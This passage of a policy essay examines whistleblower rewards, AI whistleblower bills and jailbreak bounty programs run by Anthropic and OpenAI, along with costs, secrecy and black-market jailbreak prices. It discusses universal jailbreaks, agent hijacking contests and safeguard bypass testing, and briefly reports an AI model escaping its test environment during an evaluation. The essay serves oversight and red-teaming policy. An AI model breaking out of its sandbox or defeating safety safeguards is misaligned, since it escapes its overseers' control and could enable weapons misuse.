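British financial regulators looked at the American programs and decided against copying them. A parliamentary commission on banking had asked them to study the idea in 2013, and in July 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority told Parliament that they had found no empirical evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports. They pointed out that awards went to only a few people and generated large legal fees. They also feared that rewards would undermine companies' internal reporting systems, encourage malicious reports and entrapment, and make informers less convincing as witnesses.

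Most of these objections are practical, and some concern evidence that has since grown. But the regulators looked at the same American programs that Congress had recently expanded, and reached the opposite conclusion.

Other British agencies were more willing to pay informants. The competition authority was already offering up to £100,000 for information about illegal cartels when the financial regulators decided against rewards, and it raised the maximum to £250,000 in 2023. In February 2024 Nick Ephgrave, then director of the Serious Fraud Office, publicly called for paying whistleblowers. In November 2025 the tax authority introduced a scheme much like the American ones. It offers informants 15 to 30 percent of the extra tax collected when their information brings in at least £1.5 million.

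The objections of 2014 also apply to tax informers, who can be just as greedy, vindictive or mistaken. Officials may treat them differently because a tax authority can see the benefit in its own accounts. These decisions show that a government can regard the same payment as corrupting in one field and sensible in another, and that official resistance can weaken within about a decade. But the decisions were made by officials, so they do not show that the British public has come to like paid informers, and the financial regulators have not had to reverse their own decision.

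### What the AI bills offer

American lawmakers have so far offered AI whistleblowers protection but not payment. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the main federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, in May 2025. Its stated purpose is to prohibit employment discrimination against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. An employee whose company punished her for such a report could complain to the Department of Labor and then seek her job back, double back pay and damages, according to the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group.

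Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, consider this bill the strongest of the current proposals. It would cover an employee who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if her company has broken no law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill that would provide nearly the same protections and extend them to contractors.

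The Great American AI Act, a draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is much broader overall, but its whistleblower protection is narrower. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office says the bill would protect employees and independent contractors who lawfully report a violation of federal AI law. They could get their jobs back with double back pay, but the summary mentions no award for reporting.

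Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. The law protects people who report violations of it. It also protects people who warn of dangers, but only catastrophic ones, defined as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. It doesn't offer awards for reports.

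| Measure | What it covers | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Violations, and substantial and specific dangers | Introduced May 2025; supporters still urging passage in September 2026 |
| Defense bill amendment | Nearly the same, with contractors included | Offered June 2026; defense bill unfinished in mid-October |
| Great American AI Act | Violations of federal AI law | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
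| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |

The federal proposals have moved slowly. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) described the act as a discussion draft that nobody had formally introduced. Obernolte and Trahan followed it in July with the FRONTIER Act, an oversight bill developed from the same framework. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed that bill as pending before a House committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by September 17.

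The defense bill is a better vehicle because Congress passes one every year. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version by mid-October. Congress still had to agree on a final text, which might not include every amendment offered.

Advocates have mostly asked for better protection. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) proposed changes to Grassley's bill, covering what people may report, who is protected, penalties, remedies and reporting channels. Sayidali and colleagues worry especially about secrecy agreements. The bills would stop a company from enforcing one against a whistleblower, but an employee who doesn't know that may never report anything. The SEC prohibits companies from imposing such agreements at all, and can punish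 them even if nobody was silenced. One case in 2024 ended in an $18 million penalty.

Another gap is that the bills cover only people a company pays, so an unpaid academic who finds something dangerous in a model would have no protection if the company cut off her access or sued her. The SEC has paid outsiders for years. An AI award limited to employees would miss people like Markopolos, who never worked for Madoff.

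Nothing in the bills suggests that lawmakers left out awards because they find them distasteful, and Grassley has long supported paying people who report fraud. A bill that only bans retaliation may be easier to pass. Beri and Baker warn that companies could use a very generous program as an excuse to resist other rules, such as audits, and suggest that introducing awards gradually may work better.

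### When the danger breaks no law

There is also a more basic difficulty with copying the SEC. The standard award is

award = share × penalty collected

and if the danger breaks no law, the penalty is zero. A share of 10, 30 or even 90 percent of zero pays nothing.

Many of the most serious AI dangers fall into this gap. Sayidali and colleagues describe how an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Suppose an employee had foreseen this and warned the government a month earlier. She would have been reporting a weakness in a test, and probably no offense would have taken place yet. If the government had listened and OpenAI had fixed the problem, there would have been no breakout and no fine, so she would have been less likely to earn a reward than if her warning had been ignored.

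Whistleblower awards are a much easier fit for AI chip smuggling, because it is already illegal and nobody has to decide how dangerous a chip is before paying for a tip. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and the civil penalty for selling them there without a license can reach twice the value of the sale. Smuggling $50 million worth of chips could therefore bring a penalty of up to $100 million, and an award of 10 to 30 percent of that would be $10 million to $30 million. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed awards on this scale in April 2025, in the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. Beri and Baker also suggest that a whistleblower program could alert the agency that enforces the export rules to smuggling cases.

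New laws could allow people who report some AI dangers to receive a share of the resulting fine. The Great American AI Act would require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. An employee who revealed that her company was ignoring its plan would then be reporting a violation, and Congress could entitle her to part of the fine.

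Even then, the award might not cover her losses. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. (OpenAI backed down after press coverage.) To replace $2 million, a 10 percent award would require a fine of $20 million, or 20 days at the maximum rate, and a 30 percent award would require a fine of about $6.7 million. If she thought the government had only a one-in-four chance of collecting anything, the fine would have to be four times as large for her to break even on average, even before counting her future salary.

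A plan also can't list dangers that nobody has thought of, and a company could follow its plan fully and still build something reckless. To reward a warning about that, someone would have to offer a fixed sum that didn't depend on a penalty. The Effective Altruism Forum essay points to such a proposal, for organizations to pay large amounts to people who disclose serious AI risks that a company is keeping private. The payer would have to judge whether the danger was real and how much the warning was worth, without a fine or a court's finding as a guide.

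## How have paid schemes been described and designed to head off objection?

People who run a disputed market can remove the part of the deal that others object to, or describe the same deal in words that others mind less. Kidney exchange and life insurance are examples of changing the deal. AI companies have changed both their rules and their wording.

### A swap and a restriction

Kidney exchange replaces cash with a swap. Suppose Ann needs a kidney and her husband Ben wants to give her one, but their blood types are incompatible. Carla also needs a kidney, and her brother Dev can't give her his for the same reason. If Ben's kidney suits Carla and Dev's suits Ann, surgeons can do both transplants without anyone paying for an organ.

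Roth helped design such exchanges, and in 2006 he and his colleagues described a new kind in a transplant journal. The same issue carried the proposal to pay kidney donors $5,000 and the editorial attacking it, but nobody attacked the exchange. Early the next year both houses of Congress passed bills endorsing kidney exchange, and the measure became law that December.

When people accept a gift but object to a sale, one option is a trade that needs no money. But a kidney swap directly helps only patients who already have a willing donor, and Roth expected even a national scheme to add only several thousand transplants a year. This approach also fails when people dislike the trade itself, as when Boston refused to let children swap their sibling priorities at schools.

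The closest equivalent in AI is companies swapping jailbreaks with each other. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that the Frontier Model Forum has arranged for its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to share such information. Each company can learn of weaknesses the others found without paying for them. Outside testers have no model of their own to protect, so they need some other reward.

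Life insurance continued to pay cash but restricted who could receive it. In the early 1800s, many people thought it wrong to set a price on a life and bet on the date of death. There was also a practical danger that a stranger who insured someone's life for a large sum might be tempted to kill them. Insurable-interest laws therefore allow a policy only for someone with a stake in the insured person's survival, such as a spouse.

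The principle here is to keep the payment away from anyone who would profit from the harm, which the laws do imperfectly. In the 1911 case in which Justice Holmes warned of a "sinister counter interest", a man who needed money for an operation had sold the policy on his own life to a doctor for $100 and a promise to pay the remaining premiums. The Supreme Court allowed the sale, so a stranger who could not take out a policy on someone's life could still buy one from the person insured.

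For a jailbreak bounty, the principle means that a tester should do better by reporting a method than by selling it, and that the judge should not gain by declaring that the method failed. OpenAI addresses the tester's incentive by paying for private reports and forbidding disclosure, but it does not address the judge's incentive, because it judges the entries itself.

### What the companies say they are buying

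Anthropic set the pattern in August 2024, when it asked "security and safety researchers" to find "flaws in the mitigations we use to prevent misuse of our models". It linked the scheme to voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the White House and under a G7 code of conduct. The headline of Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) also used the word "flaws", but referred to the researchers as "hackers".

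For its public demo in February 2025, Anthropic invited readers to try red-teaming Claude. It arranged the questions in levels, like a game, but stated plainly that they concerned chemical weapons and explained why it wanted people to attack its product. In May, Anthropic asked testers to "stress-test" its safety measures, a phrase that suggests an engineering test.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced its first biological bounty under the heading "Invitation", asking researchers to defeat a "ten-level bio/chem challenge". Its announcement for GPT-5 that September was nearly identical. In April 2026 OpenAI listed the next round on its grants website with a value of "$0.00 to $25,000.00", as if the prize were a grant. In July it kept the "Invitation" heading but dropped "bug" from the program's name, which became the Bio Bounty Program.

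In every case, the company presents itself as paying for a flaw in a defense, not for knowledge about weapons. This is broadly accurate. In its demo, for instance, Anthropic could already get the dangerous answers from a model without safeguards and needed only to learn how someone could get them despite the safeguards. But the tester had to obtain those answers to prove that her method worked, and she may not have known them before.

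OpenAI's four texts never use the word "weapon". They refer to "biorisks", "bio safety questions" and a "biosafety challenge". Among laboratory scientists, biosafety usually means preventing accidental infections and escapes, while biosecurity means preventing theft and deliberate misuse. OpenAI is worried about deliberate misuse, and its "safety questions" are ones the model should refuse. A specialist will understand this at once, but other readers might think the questions are about laboratory safety.

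OpenAI also does not say how it judges entries, whether anyone won an earlier round, or whether it will tell a government what the testers find. It has a good reason to withhold the questions, which might be hazardous in themselves or help people prepare, but that reason does not apply to the other omissions.

Anthropic had to name the weapons in its job advertisement, which caused alarm in March 2026, to attract the right specialists. A bounty announcement can be vaguer because experienced red-teamers already know what a universal jailbreak is for.

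### What each rule is for

*Vetting* is meant to keep the prize from attracting the wrong people and to keep dangerous answers away from anyone who might use them. OpenAI invites testers it trusts and reviews applications from others. In 2025 it asked applicants for a track record and a 150-word plan, but by July 2026 it asked only for a name, affiliation and experience. Anthropic applies the same idea to hacking. In its account of Fable 5's safeguards, it wrote that legitimate attacks differ from harmful ones in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". However, someone a company turns away can still find a jailbreak, and then has no approved place to send it.

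*Nondisclosure agreements* address the fear that a leak could harm third parties. Anthropic's agreement goes further than is needed to prevent such harm, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that testers need the company's consent to reveal even flaws it has already fixed. *Private platforms* serve a similar purpose by letting testers work and report out of public view. They also help a company tell an approved test from a real attack.

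A *fixed set of questions* answers the complaint that a company is paying people to invent new ways of causing harm. The tester doesn't choose the subject and earns nothing extra for an answer more frightening than the challenge requires. Asking for one method that answers everything also filters out lucky successes. If a method had an 80 percent chance of working on each question, and the questions were independent, its chance of clearing all ten would be

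0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

With five questions the chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. OpenAI made the challenge easier in this respect when it cut the number from ten to five in April 2026, although the five questions could be harder.

*Government partners* help companies answer the objection that they shouldn't supervise themselves. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI's staff had access to versions of OpenAI's models that would answer anything, and found more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent. CAISI, the American government's testing center, found two flaws that could let an attacker take over a ChatGPT agent session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The contents list of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 safety report puts the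 biological bounty directly after evaluations by CAISI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. This makes the bounty look like another outside evaluation, although OpenAI sets the questions and marks the answers.

After the government restricted Fable 5, Anthropic also promised official partners earlier access to powerful new models, Quartz reported. This work is all voluntary, so an official tester who annoys a company could lose access.

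*Coordinated disclosure* is for people who think the public should eventually learn of a flaw. The finder reports it privately, the company has a limited time to fix it, and then the finder can publish. Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 works roughly like this. Anyone can use it without signing a nondisclosure agreement. Finders can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they can warn other companies whose models have the same weakness.

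Anthropic pays people for biological jailbreaks but requires confidentiality. Its open reporting scheme is unpaid. Comparing the two schemes therefore can't show whether people object to the payment.

*Rewards other than plain cash* could make a payment look less like a purchase. In the Gray Swan contests that Kahn described, the payment is a prize. Google's security program has long let finders donate their rewards to charity and offered to double the donation. OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention donations or credits in their biological announcements, and it isn't clear they would gain much by adding them. In the survey on paying kidney donors, support was no lower for cash than for tax credits and vouchers. Vouchers are still a form of payment, unlike kidney exchange, which removed payment altogether.

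### From occasional calls to a standing program

Until July 2026, OpenAI bought biological jailbreaks in short campaigns, each tied to a particular model. In the March rules for its public OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, it still described running these campaigns "periodically". OpenAI calls the new arrangement an "ongoing private program". Applications stay open, earlier applicants need not apply again, and OpenAI can add new models without another call for applications.

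This should improve the testing, because a safeguard can fail at any time and in some months under the old system OpenAI wasn't paying any outsider to look for a biological jailbreak. But with each of the old calls, journalists could report the terms and programmers could complain about them. A program that runs continuously, with no new launches, will attract less of both. OpenAI announced the change, so there is no reason to assume that it wanted to avoid attention, but the change will make public silence even harder to interpret.

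### What secrecy costs

Barton-Cooper works for MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for their developers. Both would benefit from better terms for testers, but they know the existing terms from experience. They argue that the agreements protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. If a jailbreak also works on a competitor's model, the tester may not be allowed to warn the competitor. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, made a similar point in May, calling universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

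A tester's silence can lower the severity rating of the flaw she found. Anthropic's draft severity scale includes how easily an attacker could obtain a method, and a method that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero on that factor. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but outsiders who can't see the flaw can't tell how much of a low rating is due to the tester's silence.

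Some researchers refuse such terms. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's bounty program, told Barton-Cooper and Gleave that she couldn't see why anyone would sign an agreement for "the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", especially when they might not be paid. One forum user quoted in the essay said that the GPT-5.5 bounty was well within their interests but that the agreement was "a lot to ask". Nobody has counted the people who stay away for this reason. Losing even a few could matter, because very few people can find a universal jailbreak.

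Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than about biological ones because it came under government pressure over Fable 5, not because biology is more dangerous. They may be right, but biology does have a special problem. A company can block a jailbreak, but it can't recall a dangerous answer that someone has already published. That is a strong reason to keep answers and working prompts secret indefinitely, but a much weaker reason to stop a tester from saying that a safeguard failed once it has been repaired.

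Their proposal follows this distinction. Testers would keep harmful answers and full prompts secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could always inform governments and other affected companies. Companies would publish their grading standards and let an independent expert hear appeals. If a company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics.

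Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive jailbreaks, grade them, warn every affected company at once and pay the finders from a fund the companies financed. It would be modeled on a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has handled software flaws this way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI into that center's process.

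A clearinghouse would do for bounties what insurable-interest laws did for life insurance, by taking the decision about payment away from a company that gains when attacks fail. But an organization holding working jailbreaks for every leading model would be an obvious target for thieves, and the companies would have to trust it before taking part.

### Protecting testers who sign nothing

A researcher who rejects a company's agreement can still test its public models, but trying to get harmful answers usually breaks the terms of use, so the company could close her account or sue her. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue people for good-faith safety research (a legal safe harbor) and not to suspend their accounts for it (a technical safe harbor). The paper cites a 2021 case in which the state of Missouri threatened to sue a reporter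 who had pointed out a security flaw in a state website.

Companies already make such promises to people who look for ordinary security flaws. Anthropic thanks researchers who act in good faith in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. But someone who emails the company a jailbreak can't be sure that the promise covers her, because the rules of its public bounty exclude jailbreaks, direct them to a separate email address, and give Anthropic "final and sole discretion" to decide who is acting in good faith.

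Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36 percent had no channel for reporting flaws. Only 18 percent explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Reports that reach a company may also go unanswered. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the company's model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

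In its *Response to UK Secure AI Infrastructure Call for Information* (2026), HackerOne, the platform that runs Anthropic's bounties, asks the British government for "robust protections for good-faith researchers" and more testing that rewards people for what they find. HackerOne makes money from such testing, but the request is reasonable. A company that gives up its own right to sue testers still can't give them immunity from prosecution, which is why people who test whether AI models can generate child abuse imagery needed an act of Parliament.

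Legal protection for independent testers also makes vetting easier to defend, because testers who can safely report a jailbreak on their own have options besides a company's private program. Without that protection, the company controls who may look for jailbreaks and what they may say about them.

### Do the words make a difference?

Nobody has randomly assigned different descriptions to the same bounty, so the best available evidence is a rough comparison of bounties with job advertisements.

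| | The text names weapons | The text speaks of risk or safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | Anthropic's public demo, 2025: no notable protest | OpenAI's biological bounties, 2025–26: complaints mainly about terms |
| Job advertisement | Anthropic's policy manager, 2026: alarm | OpenAI's researcher, 2026: alarm |

In the table, softer wording didn't go with less alarm. Both jobs caused alarm and neither kind of bounty did, whatever the wording. "Hack the Pentagon" also did well despite its alarming name. But four cases are too few to settle the matter. News stories paired the two jobs, so the title of Anthropic's may have hurt the reception of OpenAI's, and far more people probably saw the job advertisements than the bounties. The bounties may have avoided objection because few people noticed them, or because those who did thought they were a good idea.

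There is better evidence that descriptions can matter in general. In the vaccine survey, a few sentences of argument changed many people's opinion of high pay. Rules can also affect how people see a practice. Roth quotes an 1824 editorial in *The Lancet*, a medical journal, which complained that Britain supplied anatomy schools only with the bodies of executed murderers. The editors thought this sustained the public's prejudice against dissection by making it look like part of the punishment. Parliament widened the legal supply in 1832. A bounty that admits only a private list of people and forbids them to speak may similarly make the work look more sinister than it is.

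An experiment could measure the effect of the wording directly. One group would read OpenAI's announcement, and another would read the full terms in plain language, including what a successful answer might help someone do. Both would then say whether the company should be allowed to run the scheme. The difference

support after the announcement − support after the full terms

shows how much the announcement flatters the scheme. If 70 percent approved after the announcement and 55 percent after the full terms, the wording would have gained OpenAI 15 points by leaving things out. If the difference were close to zero, the announcement would have left people with roughly the opinion they would have formed from the full terms.

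By that standard, describing the purchase as a flaw in a defense probably informs people, because it corrects the natural mistake of thinking that the company needs outsiders to teach it about weapons. The British government's cyber security agency and AISI used an even clearer name, "Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes", in guidance that accompanied AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, as Professional Security reported. The phrase is ugly, but readers can see from it what the company is paying for. The agencies broadly welcomed such programs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, but warned that having one does not make a model safe. They left open how public the programs should be.

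The name "biosafety challenge" is probably more misleading than informative, since a reader could approve of it without realizing that the winner must get a model to give answers that might help someone misuse biology. Uber's use of "bounty" was much worse, because the payment wasn't one. OpenAI could remove most of the doubt by adding one sentence to its announcement: "We will pay you to make our model answer questions it should refuse because the answers could help someone build a biological weapon, so that we can stop it from answering them."

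## When does paying to find dangers do more harm than good?

Even a bounty that a company describes honestly and runs carefully can do more harm than good. If a tester's method leaks before anyone can block it, the company has paid for the danger it hoped to prevent. People who feel uneasy about these bounties may be responding to that risk, even if they can't quantify it.

In a study for the think tank Rethink Priorities, Patrick Levermore tried to weigh the costs and benefits of AI safety bounties. He did the work in the first half of 2023, when AI companies had barely begun paying outsiders to test their models. After interviewing 11 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and HackerOne, he concluded that bounties were worth trying, but he was not confident that they would stay worthwhile as models became more capable.

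### The case for trying

Levermore hoped that bounties would produce vivid examples of AI going wrong, which could persuade policymakers to take the risks seriously. Bounties would also help companies and auditors find talented testers to hire, and provide a check on salaried testers, who may go easy on their employer. He expected few truly new discoveries. A single report would probably be of little use, but many would show a company which kinds of attack kept working.

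The closest precedent is a 2022 contest in which OpenAI offered 20 prizes, each worth $500 in credits, for feedback on problems with ChatGPT. It received 1,500 entries, so it paid an average of less than $7 in credits per entry. One researcher felt that OpenAI learned nothing valuable from them, and mostly blamed how the company had set up the contest.

Levermore thought a trial with the models of 2023 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. His main worries were that it would distract people from more valuable work, and that testers who would otherwise have posted alarming examples online would give them to a company that kept them secret. He saw greater dangers with later models. A tester might leak details of a model, get it to explain how to make a pathogen, or start an experiment she could not stop, such as a model copying itself across the internet. He advised organizers to review every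 year whether public testing was still safe, and to stop if it wasn't.

He recommended three designs, listed here in order of how much he thought each would reduce catastrophic risk.

| Design | Who may enter | Who sets the standard | Top prize | Estimated cost, besides staff time | Closest scheme since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability bounty | Anyone | An independent organization or government, with published thresholds | $1 million | $500,000 | Gray Swan Arena, in part |
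| Company contest | Anyone | The company, with a panel judging by broad criteria | $10,000 | $50,000 | OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, but without published findings |
| Trusted testers | About 20 vetted people with access to private systems | The company and an outside organizer | $100,000 | $260,000 | Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological bounties |

Companies have mostly chosen trusted testers for biology, the design Levermore ranked last. No existing program closely matches his preferred design, which uses an independent organizer. Gray Swan is independent, but in the contest Kahn described, AI companies supplied the prize money and entrants hijacked agents instead of demonstrating new dangerous abilities. Levermore had predicted that an independent organizer would probably need money from philanthropists or the public, because safety benefits everyone and the organizer would capture little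 of the value.

The biological bounties support his worry about secrecy, since they forbid testers to publish what they find. His other fears have not come true so far. No leak from a jailbreak bounty has become public, although a company would have little reason to announce one. He also expected AI bounties to get worse press than software bounties, because the harms would more often affect the public, and he suggested gentler names such as "collaborative safeguarding". The press has been mild, though few people have noticed the bounties.

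It is much less clear whether bounties have made models safer. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* urges companies to study this, because the programs may make a negligible difference. No company seems to have published an answer.

### A simple test

One formula can hold most of the hopes and fears about a bounty:

net benefit = p × f × H − q × L − c

Here p is the chance that the payment uncovers a flaw nobody would otherwise report, f is the chance that the company fixes it before anyone misuses it, and H is the harm the fix prevents. On the downside, q is the chance of a leak, L is the harm it would do, and c is the cost of running the scheme.

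Suppose that p is 0.3, f is 0.5, H and L are each $10 million, q is 0.02 and c is $0.2 million. These numbers are inventions, not estimates. They give

0.3 × 0.5 × $10 million − 0.02 × $10 million − $0.2 million = +$1.1 million

Now suppose that the company is much worse at fixing flaws, and f is only 0.05. The expected benefit falls from $1.5 million to $0.15 million, but the expected harm from a leak and the running costs still total $0.4 million. The bounty therefore has a net loss of $0.25 million. If the other numbers stay the same, it breaks even when f is about 0.13.

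The ability to fix a flaw matters so much because it multiplies the entire benefit of finding the flaw but reduces neither the payment nor the risk of a leak. A company that buys a jailbreak it can't block has still paid the tester, and the method could now leak from one more person and one more set of files.

The formula also clarifies Levermore's doubt about more capable models. If models become ten times as dangerous, H and L might both rise to $100 million. The net benefit would then grow to $12.8 million with f at 0.5, and the loss would grow to $0.7 million with f at 0.05. Greater danger therefore magnifies a bounty's existing net benefit or loss. Levermore's pessimism makes sense only if something else changes too, for example if fixes become harder, leaks become more likely, or the harm from a leak grows faster than the harm a fix prevents.

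The value of p depends on who else is looking for flaws. *Policy Pulse* reported in July 2026 that AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within hours. A company gains nothing by paying an outsider for a flaw that government testers are about to report. By contrast, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak of that model, so one more tester would probably have failed too. Bounties add most when outsiders can find a flaw that the usual testers would miss.

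### Can companies fix what they buy?

The evidence on f is mixed. Anthropic blocked the method that Amazon reported in Fable 5, but conceded that software flaws are generally easier to patch than jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who are more hopeful, dispute Google's view that jailbreaks take long-term work to fix. They say some methods let a company block a whole class of attacks after seeing a few examples.

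People can find flaws in ordinary software much faster than they fix them. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported that the security company Endor Labs looked at thousands of confirmed flaws that had recently come to light in open-source software, and that maintainers had patched fewer than 5 percent. Some of the rest may have been too new to have a patch. Volunteers also maintain much of this software, whereas an AI company has paid staff and controls its own model. Still, the 0.05 in the example is not absurdly low.

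A company also has to want to fix the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a developer might avoid documenting risks because the record could later help someone prove negligence. A company that fears lawsuits may prefer not to receive reports of flaws for the same reason. In April 2026 OpenAI testified for a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm from advanced AI, then retreated from that position after a public backlash.

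Even a perfect fix achieves little if an attacker can easily switch to another method. Research by one of the two authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models it tested. Suppose that, because attackers have so many substitutes, blocking one jailbreak prevents only $100,000 of harm and leaking one causes only about $100,000. With the other numbers unchanged and f back at 0.5, the bounty loses about $0.19 million, nearly all of it running costs. It would be a waste of money rather than a danger, unless the company could use a reported jailbreak to block many others at once.

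When no fix is available, the company can restrict the model or withdraw it. Levermore thought a serious enough finding could justify this, and Anthropic's draft severity scale lets a judge rate a jailbreak as more severe if it has no quick fix. So f should include the chance that a company withdraws its product, a decision that depends on money as much as engineering.

### What the formula leaves out

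The formula has no term for overreaction. When the government restricted Fable 5 over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor, Anthropic had to disable a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Amazon's researchers weren't working for a bounty, but a paid finding could have the same effect.

Safeguards have drawbacks besides blocking harmless requests. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customers' data with Fable 5, partly to study jailbreaks, and acknowledged that this had "real costs for us with customers".

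The formula also leaves out two benefits of bounties. A bounty can train people or bring them to a company's attention, and their findings can give the public a useful warning, though secrecy removes much of that second benefit.

It also adds up everybody's gains and losses, while a company mostly counts its own. Suppose the company in the first example would bear only 10 percent of the harm from misuse or a leak but all the running costs. Its own calculation would be

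0.3 × 0.5 × $1 million − 0.02 × $1 million − $0.2 million = −$0.07 million

It would turn down a bounty worth $1.1 million to the world. One of Levermore's contacts argued that companies already had enough reason to prevent misuse on their own. Levermore disagreed, expecting market forces to produce some of this work but less than society needed.

Finally, two risks can have the same expected cost even if only one could be catastrophic. A 2 percent chance of losing $10 million and a 0.0002 percent chance of losing $100 billion both have an expected cost of $200,000. Many people would reasonably worry more about the second, and nobody could estimate its probability with any confidence.

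### Waiting, selling and learning

Payment can also lead testers to hoard findings until the price rises. When OpenAI doubled its biological reward in July 2026, the new amount applied to GPT-5.5 as well as GPT-5.6. Anyone who had found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in the spring and kept quiet could then have earned $50,000 for it instead of $25,000. There is no sign that anyone did this, and outsiders could not have known that an increase was coming. But some researchers did withhold browser flaws until Microsoft released the final version, when brokers would buy them.

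Waiting to report a flaw is risky, because a rival may report it first or the company may happen to block it. Even a tester who knew the reward would double should wait only if her chance of losing it in the meantime was below half. A bonus for reports in the first weeks after a model's release would make waiting even less attractive.

A second danger is that a bounty will teach skills to people who later misuse them. Alex Rice, then HackerOne's chief technology officer, told Levermore that it was exceptionally rare for people to learn ethical hacking and then turn to crime, and that criminal groups train their own recruits. Rice's company sells bounty programs, but he has a point. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram teaches its members to jailbreak AI models, and it evidently didn't need a bounty to do so.

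But "exceptionally rare" is more comforting for software than for biology. HackerOne had about a million registered users in 2021. Fewer than 1 percent of its accounts have ever earned a cash prize, and in its surveys users rank learning new skills above money. If one in 100,000 of those users turned to crime, the ten new criminals would hardly affect the market in stolen passwords, but ten people who knew how to get weapons advice from a chatbot could do great harm. This is a good argument for keeping biological bounties small and vetting the testers.

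### What do jailbreaks sell for?

The third danger is that testers will sell what they find to the highest bidder. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has cited this danger to argue for bounties, because a malicious researcher with no well-paid legal outlet may go to the black market. The argument is stronger if companies pay at least as much as criminals do.

OpenAI publicly offers $50,000 for a universal biological jailbreak. Prices on the illegal market are much less clear, although criminals have sold AI without safeguards for years. *Malla* (2024), the first systematic study of that trade, examined listings from nine underground marketplaces.

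Most of the prices that researchers have seen are far below OpenAI's:

- SC Magazine UK's *Jailbroken AI Tools sold on BreachForums* reported that sellers asked up to $5,000 for jailbroken versions of popular models.
- Todd, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, described a service that resold jailbroken access to Grok in August 2026, with a free tier and paid tiers from $12.99 to $99 a month.
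- Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) found entry-level memberships for a few dozen dollars and professional systems for thousands. It warned that prices are volatile and that many sellers are frauds.
- ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* quoted a forum user who said that low-cost jailbreak prompts were on sale through Telegram. Another seller claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model but gave no price.

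Free alternatives probably hold down the price of jailbreaks. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched three underground forums for models that people had altered to remove their safeguards. Of the 32 relevant listings it found, 20 promoted applications built on such models. In the other 12, users shared instructions for making your own. Someone who can use an altered model doesn't need to buy a jailbreak for a protected one, unless the protected model is much more capable.

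These prices don't show that OpenAI outbids the black market, because they are mostly for access to a tool or for a method that many people can buy. OpenAI wants a rare method that defeats its biological safeguards. None of these sources gives a price for one, and a government or terrorist group that wanted one would be unlikely to advertise. A criminal can also sell the same method repeatedly, so ten buyers paying $5,000 each would match OpenAI's reward. But each sale makes the company more likely to hear of the method, and Anthropic pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for such methods.

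A company mainly needs to give testers a reason to spend weeks on the problem and report what they find. As with Microsoft's software bounties, it does not have to outbid every criminal.

### Would a ban work better?

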